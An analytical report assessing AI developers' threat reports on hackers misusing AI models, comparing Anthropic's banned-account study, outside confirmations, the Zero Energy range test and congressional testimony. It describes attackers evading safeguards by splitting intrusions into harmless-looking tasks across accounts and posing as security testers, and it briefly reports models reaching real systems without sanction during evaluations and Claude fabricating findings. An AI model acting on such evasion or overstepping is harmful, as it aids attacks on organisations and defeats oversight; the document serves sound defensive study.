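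The changes in technique also look small beside a 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. Guru and colleagues call them a "subtle directional shift". The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Guru and colleagues say the growth is concentrated among users who asked for help with lateral movement, stealing stored credentials and planting tools that keep control of a web server. But if each half contributed 416 accounts, the second half had about 94 more accounts at medium risk or above. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year, so even if all of them were in the second half, they would explain little more than half of the rise.

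The stable mix of techniques is also a problem for the detection explanation, because catching a different kind of attacker should change the mix. It fits most easily with a change in something else that affects the score, such as the number of detection hits, the interface or the classifiers' ratings of impact.

Evidence from outside the study makes some real growth likely. Public hacking frameworks spread during 2026, and Cisco Talos and Amazon found, independently of Anthropic's records, that people were using them. Models also became more capable. But much of this evidence dates from after March 2026, and none of it supports a particular rate of growth. Although the 1.7-fold rise accurately describes Anthropic's sample, it is a poor estimate of how quickly attackers as a whole became more dangerous.

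In one part of its summary, Anthropic carefully calls the rising share of riskier accounts "evidence consistent with" AI helping to make attackers more threatening. Elsewhere in the summary, it concludes that malicious users are applying AI in ways that make them more dangerous. In the full study, it goes further and says that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The rising share can't show that, because it can go up while the total falls.

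### No comparison group and no rival models

The study covers only accounts that used Claude, so it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. Guru and colleagues nevertheless discuss the scores as a guide to uplift. An account can get a high score because its owner has clear criminal intent, attacks important targets and uses a risky interface, even if Claude saved the owner only an afternoon's work.

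Accounts get more points for using Claude Code than for using an ordinary chat, which is reasonable because an agent can automate an attack. But if hackers moved from chat to Claude Code during the year, as many programmers did, their scores would rise even if they were asking for the same malware.

Guru and colleagues do have some evidence against this. They found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only chat, only programmatic access or only agentic coding tools. This is odd because the score treats the interfaces differently, but selection may explain it. A chat user may need to make more openly criminal requests to get banned with enough detail for the study. The chat users in the sample would then have unusually bad intent, which would offset the points they lost for using chat.

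The study also has no data on other companies' models. Attackers who switched from ChatGPT or an open-weight model to Claude would look like new misuse to Anthropic, even though the total number of AI-assisted hackers had not grown. Attackers who left Claude would disappear from the data. Serious hackers might have been especially likely to choose Claude in the second half of the year if they thought it was the best at coding, which alone could have raised the share of riskier accounts.

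### Data that would separate misuse from detection

Anthropic could test whether improved detectors explain the rise in the higher-risk share from about 33% to 56% by applying one unchanged set of detectors and one scoring method to records it probably already has from both halves of the year. If the share still rose by the same amount, improved detectors could not be the reason. The test requires enough stored activity from accounts Anthropic didn't ban at the time, which its privacy rules may not allow it to keep.

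Anthropic could also divide the accounts by how it found them. Some of its earlier cases began with reports from other organisations, and those tips don't depend directly on its classifiers. A similar rise among accounts found through outside tips would be much better evidence of a real change, though the outside investigators may also have improved. Publishing each part of the score separately for the two halves would also help, because growth in confirmed harm to victims would be more worrying than growth in detection hits or in the use of Claude Code.

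Test accounts would measure detection most directly. Anthropic's staff or outside testers could imitate attackers at several levels of risk, without telling the team that runs the detectors, and count how many of the test accounts the team caught. Repeating the same tests every six months would show whether higher-risk accounts had become easier to catch, and by how much. In the hypothetical example, the tests would show the change from 1.15 to 2.97, and readers could correct for it. The tests would have to resemble what attackers do, which keeps changing.

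A random sample of all accounts would not depend on the detectors, but malicious accounts are probably very rare. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a hacker, reviewers would have to examine ten million to find about a hundred. Sampling more heavily from accounts that discuss computer security would make this manageable, as long as the reviewers adjusted for the oversampling. They would also have to tell criminals from the many security professionals who make similar requests for legitimate reasons.

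None of these methods would show whether attackers had merely moved between companies. To find out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would need to score accounts the same way and publish the results for the same periods, along with the numbers of active users and bans for hacking.

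## Checks from victims, security firms, governments and controlled tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control most of the evidence for their claims about attackers, but victims, security companies and governments sometimes have their own evidence of the same attacks. A claim is confirmed if this independent evidence shows both that the attack happened and that AI played the part the developer describes. It is partly supported if the evidence shows that the attack happened but the developer is the only source for the AI's part in it. Many claims have no support from outside the developer.

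### Two confirmed cases

Google's account of PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that Russian hackers used against Ukraine, has the strongest support. Ukraine's CERT-UA separately reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. The AI's role is also easy to check because the program's code contains the requests to the model.

OpenAI's account of the Chinese-speaking group that sent phishing emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry also has good support. Volexity, which tracks the group as UTA0388, investigated the attacks and suspected from the group's behaviour that it was using AI, which is consistent with OpenAI's records.

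AI played a modest part in both cases. No outsider has confirmed anything as striking as Anthropic's claim that Claude carried out most of an espionage campaign.

### Microsoft and the hotel WiFi attacks

Of Anthropic's 2026 hacking cases, the one about the Russian group GTG-20006 has the most outside support. In July, two months before Anthropic, Microsoft (2026) described the group's attacks on hotel guests and named the campaign CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft calls the attackers Storm-2945 and considers them part of Midnight Blizzard. The security company ReliaQuest had reported some of the same activity eight days before Microsoft. According to SecurityWeek, ReliaQuest saw similarities to an operation by APT28, a different Russian group, but did not clearly attribute the activity to anyone.

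Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts match well. Both describe attackers who redirected hotel guests to fake software updates and installed malware that blocked updates to the victim's security software. Microsoft noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had gained access to a service the venues shared. Anthropic later reported break-ins at three or more companies that run hotel WiFi, which would explain the pattern Microsoft saw.

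The accounts differ on the targets. ReliaQuest found attempts to steal the passwords of travelling employees in industries such as finance, law and healthcare, while Anthropic says the group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Both could be right, because an attacker who controls a hotel's network can collect everyone's traffic and sort it later.

Microsoft does say it observed the group "leveraging AI to support a significant portion of these operations", but not which portion. The only specific evidence it gives is the code of one password-stealing program, whose consistent style and detailed comments suggested to Microsoft that the author might have used AI. Microsoft also saw the group quickly change another program, including the parts that avoid detection. This fits Anthropic's account of agents that rebuilt malware whenever a security product recognised it,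 but a human programmer working hard could have made the same changes.

Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so it may have learned about the group's use of AI from them. Microsoft's evidence confirms the attacks and supports the link to Russia, but Anthropic is the only source for the automated rebuilding. Anthropic's attribution adds little to Microsoft's, because Anthropic says only that its view is consistent with public reports.

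The thanks to OpenAI suggest that the company may have found the group among its own users without saying so publicly, though it may have helped in some other way.

### How the main claims compare

Google's evidence that the QUIETVAULT malware uses AI tools already installed on a victim's computer comes partly from the malware's code. Google Cloud also reports that Mandiant investigated a theft in which the malware used such tools. Investigators working for a victim are a good source, but Mandiant belongs to Google, so its investigation isn't an independent check.

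| Developer's claim | Outside evidence of the attack | Outside evidence of the AI's part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL queried a model during attacks on Ukraine | CERT-UA | The requests are in the code | Confirmed |
| A Chinese phishing group used ChatGPT | Volexity and Proofpoint | Volexity suspected AI from the group's behaviour | Confirmed |
| Attackers use public agent frameworks | Amazon and Cisco Talos | Exposed control panels record what agents did | Confirmed |
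| GTG-20006 automated much of its spying | Microsoft and ReliaQuest | Microsoft reports AI use, but had Anthropic's help | Partly supported |
| QUIETVAULT uses victims' own AI tools | None outside Google | The requests are in the code | Partly supported |
| Claude ran most of GTG-1002's espionage | None public | None public | Anthropic alone |
| One extortionist used Claude against 17 organisations | None public | None public | Anthropic alone |
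| Students, an activist and ShinyHunters affiliates used agents | None public, though outsiders can search for the published indicators | None public | Anthropic alone |
| Exploit_agent attacked without human involvement | None public | None public | Google alone |

A lack of outside confirmation is weak evidence that a developer's claim is false, because few victims publish what their investigators found, and victims' records seldom show whether a person or a model chose each command. We would expect no confirmation of Anthropic's account of the AI's role in GTG-1002 even if it were accurate.

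The exposed control panels are an exception. They confirm the general point of Anthropic's 2026 cases, that attackers have used agents to break into real organisations, but they do not confirm any of the individual cases.

### Counting breaches that involved AI

Broad surveys of breaches could show whether the developers' cases are typical. Verizon studied more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied the data. But Verizon's key findings don't include the number of breaches that involved AI.

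Its findings about attackers' use of AI come from the same banned Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, so the two publications can't confirm each other. Readers can easily miss this because the findings appear beside statistics from thousands of breaches. TechTarget mentioned the collaboration but reported that attackers had used AI for 15 techniques, which was the median for a single attacker, not the total.

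Verizon checked how many known malware programs already used each technique that attackers had asked Claude to help with. The median was 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Defenders should therefore already know how to detect most of what these attackers were building. The comparison does not measure how much faster the attackers built it with Claude's help or how many more victims they reached.

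The 2026 Verizon DBIR's language is sometimes more dramatic than its data. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion that AI's impact is "currently operational", meaning that attackers use AI to automate and scale familiar techniques. But the report's review of the year ends with VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, and calls it "a point of no return for automated threat development".

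Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI. Some readers mistook this figure for AI's share of breaches. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, for example, ran the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) made the mistake easier to make by saying that nearly a third of breaches start this way "in an AI world".

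*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025. It states that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. This is good evidence that intrusions like GTG-1002's were rare in 2025. Google, which owns Mandiant, had a commercial reason to emphasise AI, which makes the finding more believable.

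But "the direct result of AI" is a strict standard. An attacker who breaks in through an unpatched server is exploiting a basic failure, but may have found that server only because an AI agent was searching. Mandiant's investigators would also have trouble detecting that an attacker had used AI only to write a phishing email or help fix malware.

Kutscher also describes attacks becoming much faster for reasons that need not involve AI. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group. The median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's malware during the original break-in. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence that an attacker used AI.

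IBM's 2026 study of the cost of data breaches gives a much higher figure for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson (2026), more than one in four organisations had experienced an attack that used AI, up 56% from the year before, which implies about one in six in the previous year. But an "attack leveraging AI" could be anything from an imitation of an executive's voice to an agent inside a network, and victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message. IBM and Mandiant could both be right, because attackers may often use AI even when it isn't what makes the breach possible.

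### What Britain's cyber agency has seen

The best evidence from victims comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that in November 2026 the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks, mostly ARTEX. Martin adds that ARTEX was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, which would make the Commission a rare example of a named victim.

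The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the agents used tools typical attackers already had. It still described the frameworks as an uplift in capability, because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. The NCSC had its own incident reports, and its assessment agrees with the developers' more careful statements.

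The agency had sounded less certain earlier in the autumn. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Even then, experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

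The later report may simply reflect newer information. But attacks that use AI can also become more common without any increase in the total number of attacks, if attackers switch from older tools to ARTEX. The frameworks are also "noisy", meaning they generate a lot of activity defenders can recognise, so investigators may identify a larger share of these attacks than of others. The NCSC's statement is good evidence that agents now attack real organisations in Britain, but without published counts it can't show how much more damage they cause.

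The NCSC also publishes forecasts. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) of its annual review, the agency judges it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale, but unlikely that AI will change their goals. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The classified material could provide a check that nobody else can make. But the industry knowledge and public sources may include the developers' own reports, so outsiders can't tell how independent the agency's conclusions are.

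### The hardest simulated network

Discussing attacks on real organisations, the NCSC said on 24 November that attackers' AI tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. A week later, it responded to a laboratory test with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, ran the test on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising or testing attacks). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security than its earlier network, The Last Ones, and that the designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

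GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the Zero Energy network were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result is strong evidence that the model can reliably compromise this network, but weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

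The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the model's safeguards against hacking were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a comparison model, would normally have had the same head start. If it did, the error alone can't explain why the newer models did so much better. The quickest of 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, but those figures aren't typical.

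*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports average success rates on small, individual tasks.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the separate tasks but never compromised Zero Energy, so the newer models' advantage there may come more from linking many steps together than from doing any one step better. The newer models were hardly better at avoiding detection, and nobody was trying to detect them on Zero Energy. An alert security team might have stopped many of the runs.

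However, many real organisations don't have an alert security team. A test without defenders is fairly realistic for a victim like the university in Amazon's case, where nobody stopped the agents during most of a day of failed attempts.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but that it did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Irregular's hardest targets may have been better protected than Zero Energy, or protected differently.

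Security tests have also produced unplanned evidence from outside simulations. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The models had been told only to complete an evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). These incidents show that models can get into real organisations' systems without a criminal directing them, but a system with exposed credentials is much easier to enter than Zero Energy.

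### Why tests and reports of real attacks can differ

The test and Anthropic's cases describe different models under very different conditions.

| | Zero Energy test | Anthropic's 2026 hacking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus |
| Safeguards | Off | On, though attackers got past some of them |
| Human help | None | People usually chose the targets and made the main decisions |
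| Target | One well-protected simulated network | Many real organisations, often with weak passwords or unpatched software |
| Active defenders | None | Some victims presumably had them |
| Failures | The institute reported every run | Anthropic chose the most notable cases |

Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It says Mythos' safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful tasks. The safeguards may explain the lack of cases, but attackers may also have found it hard to get access, or Anthropic may have missed some of them. The developers' reports contain even less information about the models in the Zero Energy test, because Anthropic can't see what hackers do with OpenAI's models and OpenAI has published no hacking cases since those models came out.

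Safeguards can make a stronger model less useful to a criminal than a weaker one. OpenAI reports that in tests with prompts meant to get past safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but an intrusion takes many steps, and each refusal gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

Attackers also have no reason to use everything a model can do. A criminal who can log in with a stolen password gains nothing by having an AI find a new flaw. Such cases are weak evidence of the limits of the model's capability, so the NCSC can accurately say both that attackers are doing nothing new and that the models have taken a major step forward.

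Models can also help real attackers succeed before they can pass a controlled test. GTG-1002 used Claude to break into large companies and government agencies in 2025, but no model completed the attack on the institute's weakly defended test network, The Last Ones, until April 2026. These results are compatible because GTG-1002's operators guided Claude and needed only a few successes among many targets, whereas the test required a model to complete the whole attack by itself.

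If skilled attackers had used GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards against many poorly monitored networks and usually failed, their failures would conflict with the Zero Energy result, which would then be a bad guide to the real world. Nobody has published such a case.

The NCSC partly attributes the autumn's rise in attacks to cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of AI access. People who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't ban them. As such models improve, attackers may be able to work under conditions closer to those of the Zero Energy test, at least against organisations where nobody is watching the network.

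## How the reports entered judgements of AI capability

Threat reports record what attackers did, but developers, legislators and expert bodies have also used them as evidence of AI models' capabilities. A congressional committee relied almost entirely on one report. Developers' risk assessments rely mostly on tests, and at least one does not cover hacking by criminals and spies.

### Anthropic's "inflection point"

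On 3 October 2025, Anthropic argued in *Building AI for cyber defenders* that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached "an inflection point". It based this on tests of Claude, on an American government contest in which teams used language models to find software flaws, and on two sets of real attacks. The attacks were the data extortion case from August and, apparently, the campaign against Vietnam.

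The evidence of capability came from the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems in Cybench, a set taken from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February, had solved 35.9%. On CyberGym, which uses real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced known flaws in 66.7% of programs when given 30 attempts, at a cost of about $45 per program. With the same number of attempts, it found new flaws in more than 33% of projects.

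Anthropic acknowledged that real security work is more complicated than its evaluations, so a high score might have meant little on a live network. The extortion case provided evidence, which the tests could not, that Claude was also useful in a real attack. But two cases can't establish a trend, and neither the cases nor the tests measured uplift. To argue for uplift, Anthropic repeated its claim that the extortion would once have required a whole team, but it had never supported that claim with a comparison.

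Anthropic may also have had stronger evidence than it cited. It had detected GTG-1002 in mid-September, so it probably knew most of the details by 3 October, but it didn't mention the campaign until November.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had seen no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. This is compatible with Anthropic's judgement, which concerned only whether AI had become useful in practice.

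Anthropic also partly justified making Claude better at some of the same skills by pointing to the observed misuse. It assigned researchers to improve Sonnet 4.5 at finding and fixing flaws in code so that defenders could keep up. It avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware, though finding flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

### System cards and risk frameworks

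Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. They mostly assess these before release, when criminals have had no chance to misuse the model. Misuse of an older model can suggest what its successor will be able to do, but it can't replace a test of the successor.

The hacking sections of Anthropic's system cards are based on evaluations. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not trained the model specifically for hacking and that any hacking skill probably came from general improvement.

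These evaluations have become less informative as models have improved. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic admits that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The model had solved almost everything on Cybench with 30 attempts. The post also criticises Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, sets no formal threshold for hacking ability. Without one, a high score doesn't automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

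Once benchmarks are too easy, harder tests, such as Britain's simulated network Zero Energy, are a better replacement than threat reports. This is because an attacker's success shows only a minimum level of ability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows the clearest mismatch between a developer's threat reporting and its formal risk assessment. It covers four categories of catastrophic risk: two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Misuse of Claude by hackers is not among them, although the report does list threat intelligence as one of the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Yet three months earlier Anthropic had reported the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and in December it had told Congress that the response "must be urgent".

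These positions are compatible because Anthropic limited the *Risk Report* to the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and stealing data from a handful of organisations, though serious, is far smaller in scale. Anthropic also noted that its usage policy and other research deal with further concerns. Still, someone who read only the *Risk Report* would not learn that some of Anthropic's most detailed evidence of misuse concerned hacking.

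OpenAI and Google DeepMind also classify models by what they could do, so they can act before anyone misuses them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". In 2025 OpenAI applied this rating to the biological and chemical risks of two systems as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" for several kinds of risk. Also in 2025, an early warning for one of these levels led it to add safeguards to a Gemini model.

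Under OpenAI's definition, a model could deserve a "High" rating for hacking by making an existing kind of attack much more effective, even if OpenAI's investigators saw no novel attacks. In 2026, OpenAI gave two of its models the higher "Critical" rating. The outside support for that rating came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which cited the models' success on a controlled test called Zero Energy.

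### How Congress used the November 2025 report

Two weeks after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee's letter has twelve footnotes. Eleven appear to cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a newspaper article about the same campaign.

The committee wrote that the case "demonstrates" what a capable state group can now accomplish with commercial American AI. That claim about capability is reasonable if Anthropic's account is accurate, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. The committee also mentioned that Claude had fabricated credentials and findings, but still said the case shows AI reducing the resources that espionage requires. This second claim is about uplift, and supporting it would require comparing the resources used in the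 campaign with those used in a similar one without AI, which nobody had done.

In its letter, the House Homeland Security Committee repeated Anthropic's conclusion that the attack ran largely without human intervention. The committee used milder language in the headline of its press release from the same day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

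Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified on 17 December. His written statement, included in the House Homeland Security Committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), called the campaign "one data point on a trendline". The other evidence for the trend came from tests, in which models had failed most basic hacking tasks two years earlier but were beating people in some competitions by 2025. Treating the campaign as one data point gives it about the right weight, because the tests showed growing capability and the campaign showed that a state group had started to use it.

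Graham went further and said that the attack had demonstrated uplift for "dedicated, sophisticated groups". As support, Graham cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done the work of a team of ten, and gave the 80 to 90% figure as an example. Graham called the estimate "preliminary", and Anthropic did not explain it. The percentage describes only how the attackers divided the work with Claude. A group could hand 90% of its work to an AI model and be no better off if checking the results took as long as doing the work.

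The percentage also changed meaning as people repeated it.

| Source | What AI did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Committee's letter, November 2025 | "the tactical workload" |
| Graham's spoken testimony, December 2025 | "the work that previously required humans to do" |
| Graham's written testimony, December 2025 | The campaign's tasks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | "the effort involved in an intrusion" |

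Graham's spoken version is the strongest and probably the least accurate. Much of what Claude did was run scanners and other tools, and ordinary software had automated a lot of that long before.

No committee member challenged Anthropic's evidence, and some made claims that went beyond it. Josh Brecheen, a Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said attackers could now run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction". Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack "against our country". Graham described the targets in a written statement as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, but Graham did not say so.

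The case also prompted an argument about exporting computer chips to China. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips there. Graham had urged Congress to keep such chips out of China, and argued that the hackers had been forced to use an American model because export controls had held Chinese models back. The case is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, since the hackers may have had good alternatives and simply preferred Claude, as many programmers did.

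Another witness, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates, cited the campaign alongside a Stanford University study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten human testers on a live network. The study is better evidence of uplift than anything in Anthropic's report, because people and the agent attempted the same task. It is still weak evidence of how much AI would help people who were already skilled.

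Google's witness, Royal Hansen, relied on GTIG's November report to describe a shift towards malware that uses AI while it runs. In his spoken testimony, Hansen said attackers were "deploying" such malware in active operations, but in the written version they were "experimenting with" it. Legislators who heard the testimony would have come away with a stronger impression than those who read it. Google had used the same two words in its two November announcements.

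In a written answer after the hearing, Graham claimed more modestly that the campaign showed attackers "are already probing frontier AI models" for help with hacking. This claim is about attackers' use of the models, and Anthropic's records support it directly.

### The experts' more cautious reading

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew weaker conclusions from the same evidence. It attributed the 80 to 90% figure to "one AI developer" and did not adopt it as its own finding. It assessed capability mainly through benchmarks and contests, where results were uneven. One AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in the American government's contest. Another finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

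Analysts used threat reports to judge whether AI had contributed to recent trends in crime. They thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, where several sources described attackers using it. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They also thought some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI.

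That last judgement is about uplift, and the evidence for it is weak. The experts quoted a line, apparently from Anthropic's August 2025 report, about someone who "relied heavily on Claude" to write malware. But a person can rely heavily on Claude without needing it, and one of the two malware developers in that report who relied on it this way was already skilled.

The experts were more careful about AI's overall effect. They warned that threat reports "rarely allow for confident attribution" of trends to AI, because an increase in attacks could also reflect better detection or something unrelated. They also left open whether AI had let attackers carry out substantial attacks beyond their own skill.

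### What "no misuse seen" can support

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported AI systems conducting attacks from end to end in the real world. It used this, along with laboratory research in which models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from simple errors, to support the view that autonomous attacks remained limited.

The laboratory results were the stronger part of that argument. A lack of reported attacks might mean that models can't carry them out, that nobody has tried, or that nobody has noticed. The laboratory results gave a reason to favour the first explanation for the models of the time. By the end of the year, Amazon had described agents breaking into a university with almost no human help, and Google had reported an attack that it believed AI ran from start to finish.

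The tests also carried most of the weight in 2024, when OpenAI noted that hackers' limited success with GPT-4 matched what testers had found.

Developers can also find no misuse of a model that is good at hacking. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, but it did not conclude that they were bad at hacking. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model can find unknown flaws and write working exploits with little human guidance. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to it, so few criminals could misuse it. Finding no misuse is modest evidence that such restrictions work, but not evidence that the model would be harmless without them.

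### How the cases changed safeguards

Threat reports have probably had more effect on safeguards than on formal ratings of capability. A single case can show a developer how attackers got past its defences, even if the case is unusual and nobody knows how much AI helped.

The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign spread their work over many accounts and divided it into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic could already summarise everything an organisation was doing with Claude, which helps to distinguish an attacker from a security tester. But the whole attack is harder to see when the attacker appears to be many unrelated customers. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had since improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, started building an early-warning system for autonomous attacks, and begun researching ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

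In a study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users often made ordinary-looking requests and stood out mainly in how they linked them. In response, Anthropic began developing signals for long autonomous sequences and for models that choose their own next target inside a network. It also expanded its probes, which are detectors that monitor a model for signs of misuse.

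Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. This is a significant change from banning an account after an investigation, when an attack may already be under way. GTG-1002, for example, had been attacking for up to two weeks before Anthropic detected it.

Blocking is harder when defenders make the same requests as attackers. Magaziner suggested at the hearing that a model should flag any request for help finding weaknesses, since GTG-1002 had posed as a legitimate tester, but real testers need that help too. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's answer, a Cyber Verification Program that lets verified defenders continue with some higher-risk work. This makes a false cover story less useful, but it would not necessarily stop an attacker who had stolen a verified defender's account or key.

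OpenAI adopted a similar system. According to FIR Risk's *The April Inflection*, the company launched GPT-5.5 alongside a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it planned to extend to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

Anthropic set its strictest access limits because of test results rather than observed misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* describes how the company withheld its most advanced model from general release and gave a version of it to dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to find and fix flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start, so it could not wait for misuse to appear in a threat report.

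### How much weight a self-interested publisher deserves

Developers have obvious reasons to make their cases sound important. Anthropic and Google both sell AI to defenders, and both used the hearing to argue that defenders need more of it. Graham said that the hackers had probably chosen Claude for its "advanced coding and agentic capabilities", which comes close to promoting the product. The chip controls he recommended would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as Chinese hackers. On this view, readers should discount the reports as they would any company's account of its own product.

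The usual reply is that admitting misuse harms the company. Anthropic had to tell its customers that spies had deceived Claude and used it to steal from large organisations. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have banned the accounts and said nothing. Magaziner also asked Graham, who was testifying under oath, why the company had taken about two weeks to notice and what regulation would ensure adequate guardrails.

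But disclosure also benefited Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that the committee had commended the company for revealing the campaign, and at the hearing Anthropic presented its policy proposals to sympathetic legislators. On balance, disclosure may have done the company little harm, or even helped it. Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse. That may be its real motive, but outsiders can't check.

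Disclosure can embarrass a developer, which is a good reason to believe only the embarrassing parts of its report. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing claims that its safeguards failed or that Claude produced false results, so these deserve considerable trust even without outside confirmation. The claims that one operator could match a team of ten, or that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point, make its product look powerful, so they need a method readers can examine or evidence from someone else.

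Self-interest also affects which cases a company publishes, so even an accurate report can mislead readers about how common or important such attacks are. The committee and the international experts both had the Anthropic report, but the experts handled this problem better, mainly because they had other evidence to compare the report with.

Ignoring developers' reports altogether would be a mistake, because no one else has the session records. A company that expects only suspicion also has less reason to publish what it finds, and readers might then wrongly take the absence of reports as a sign of safety.
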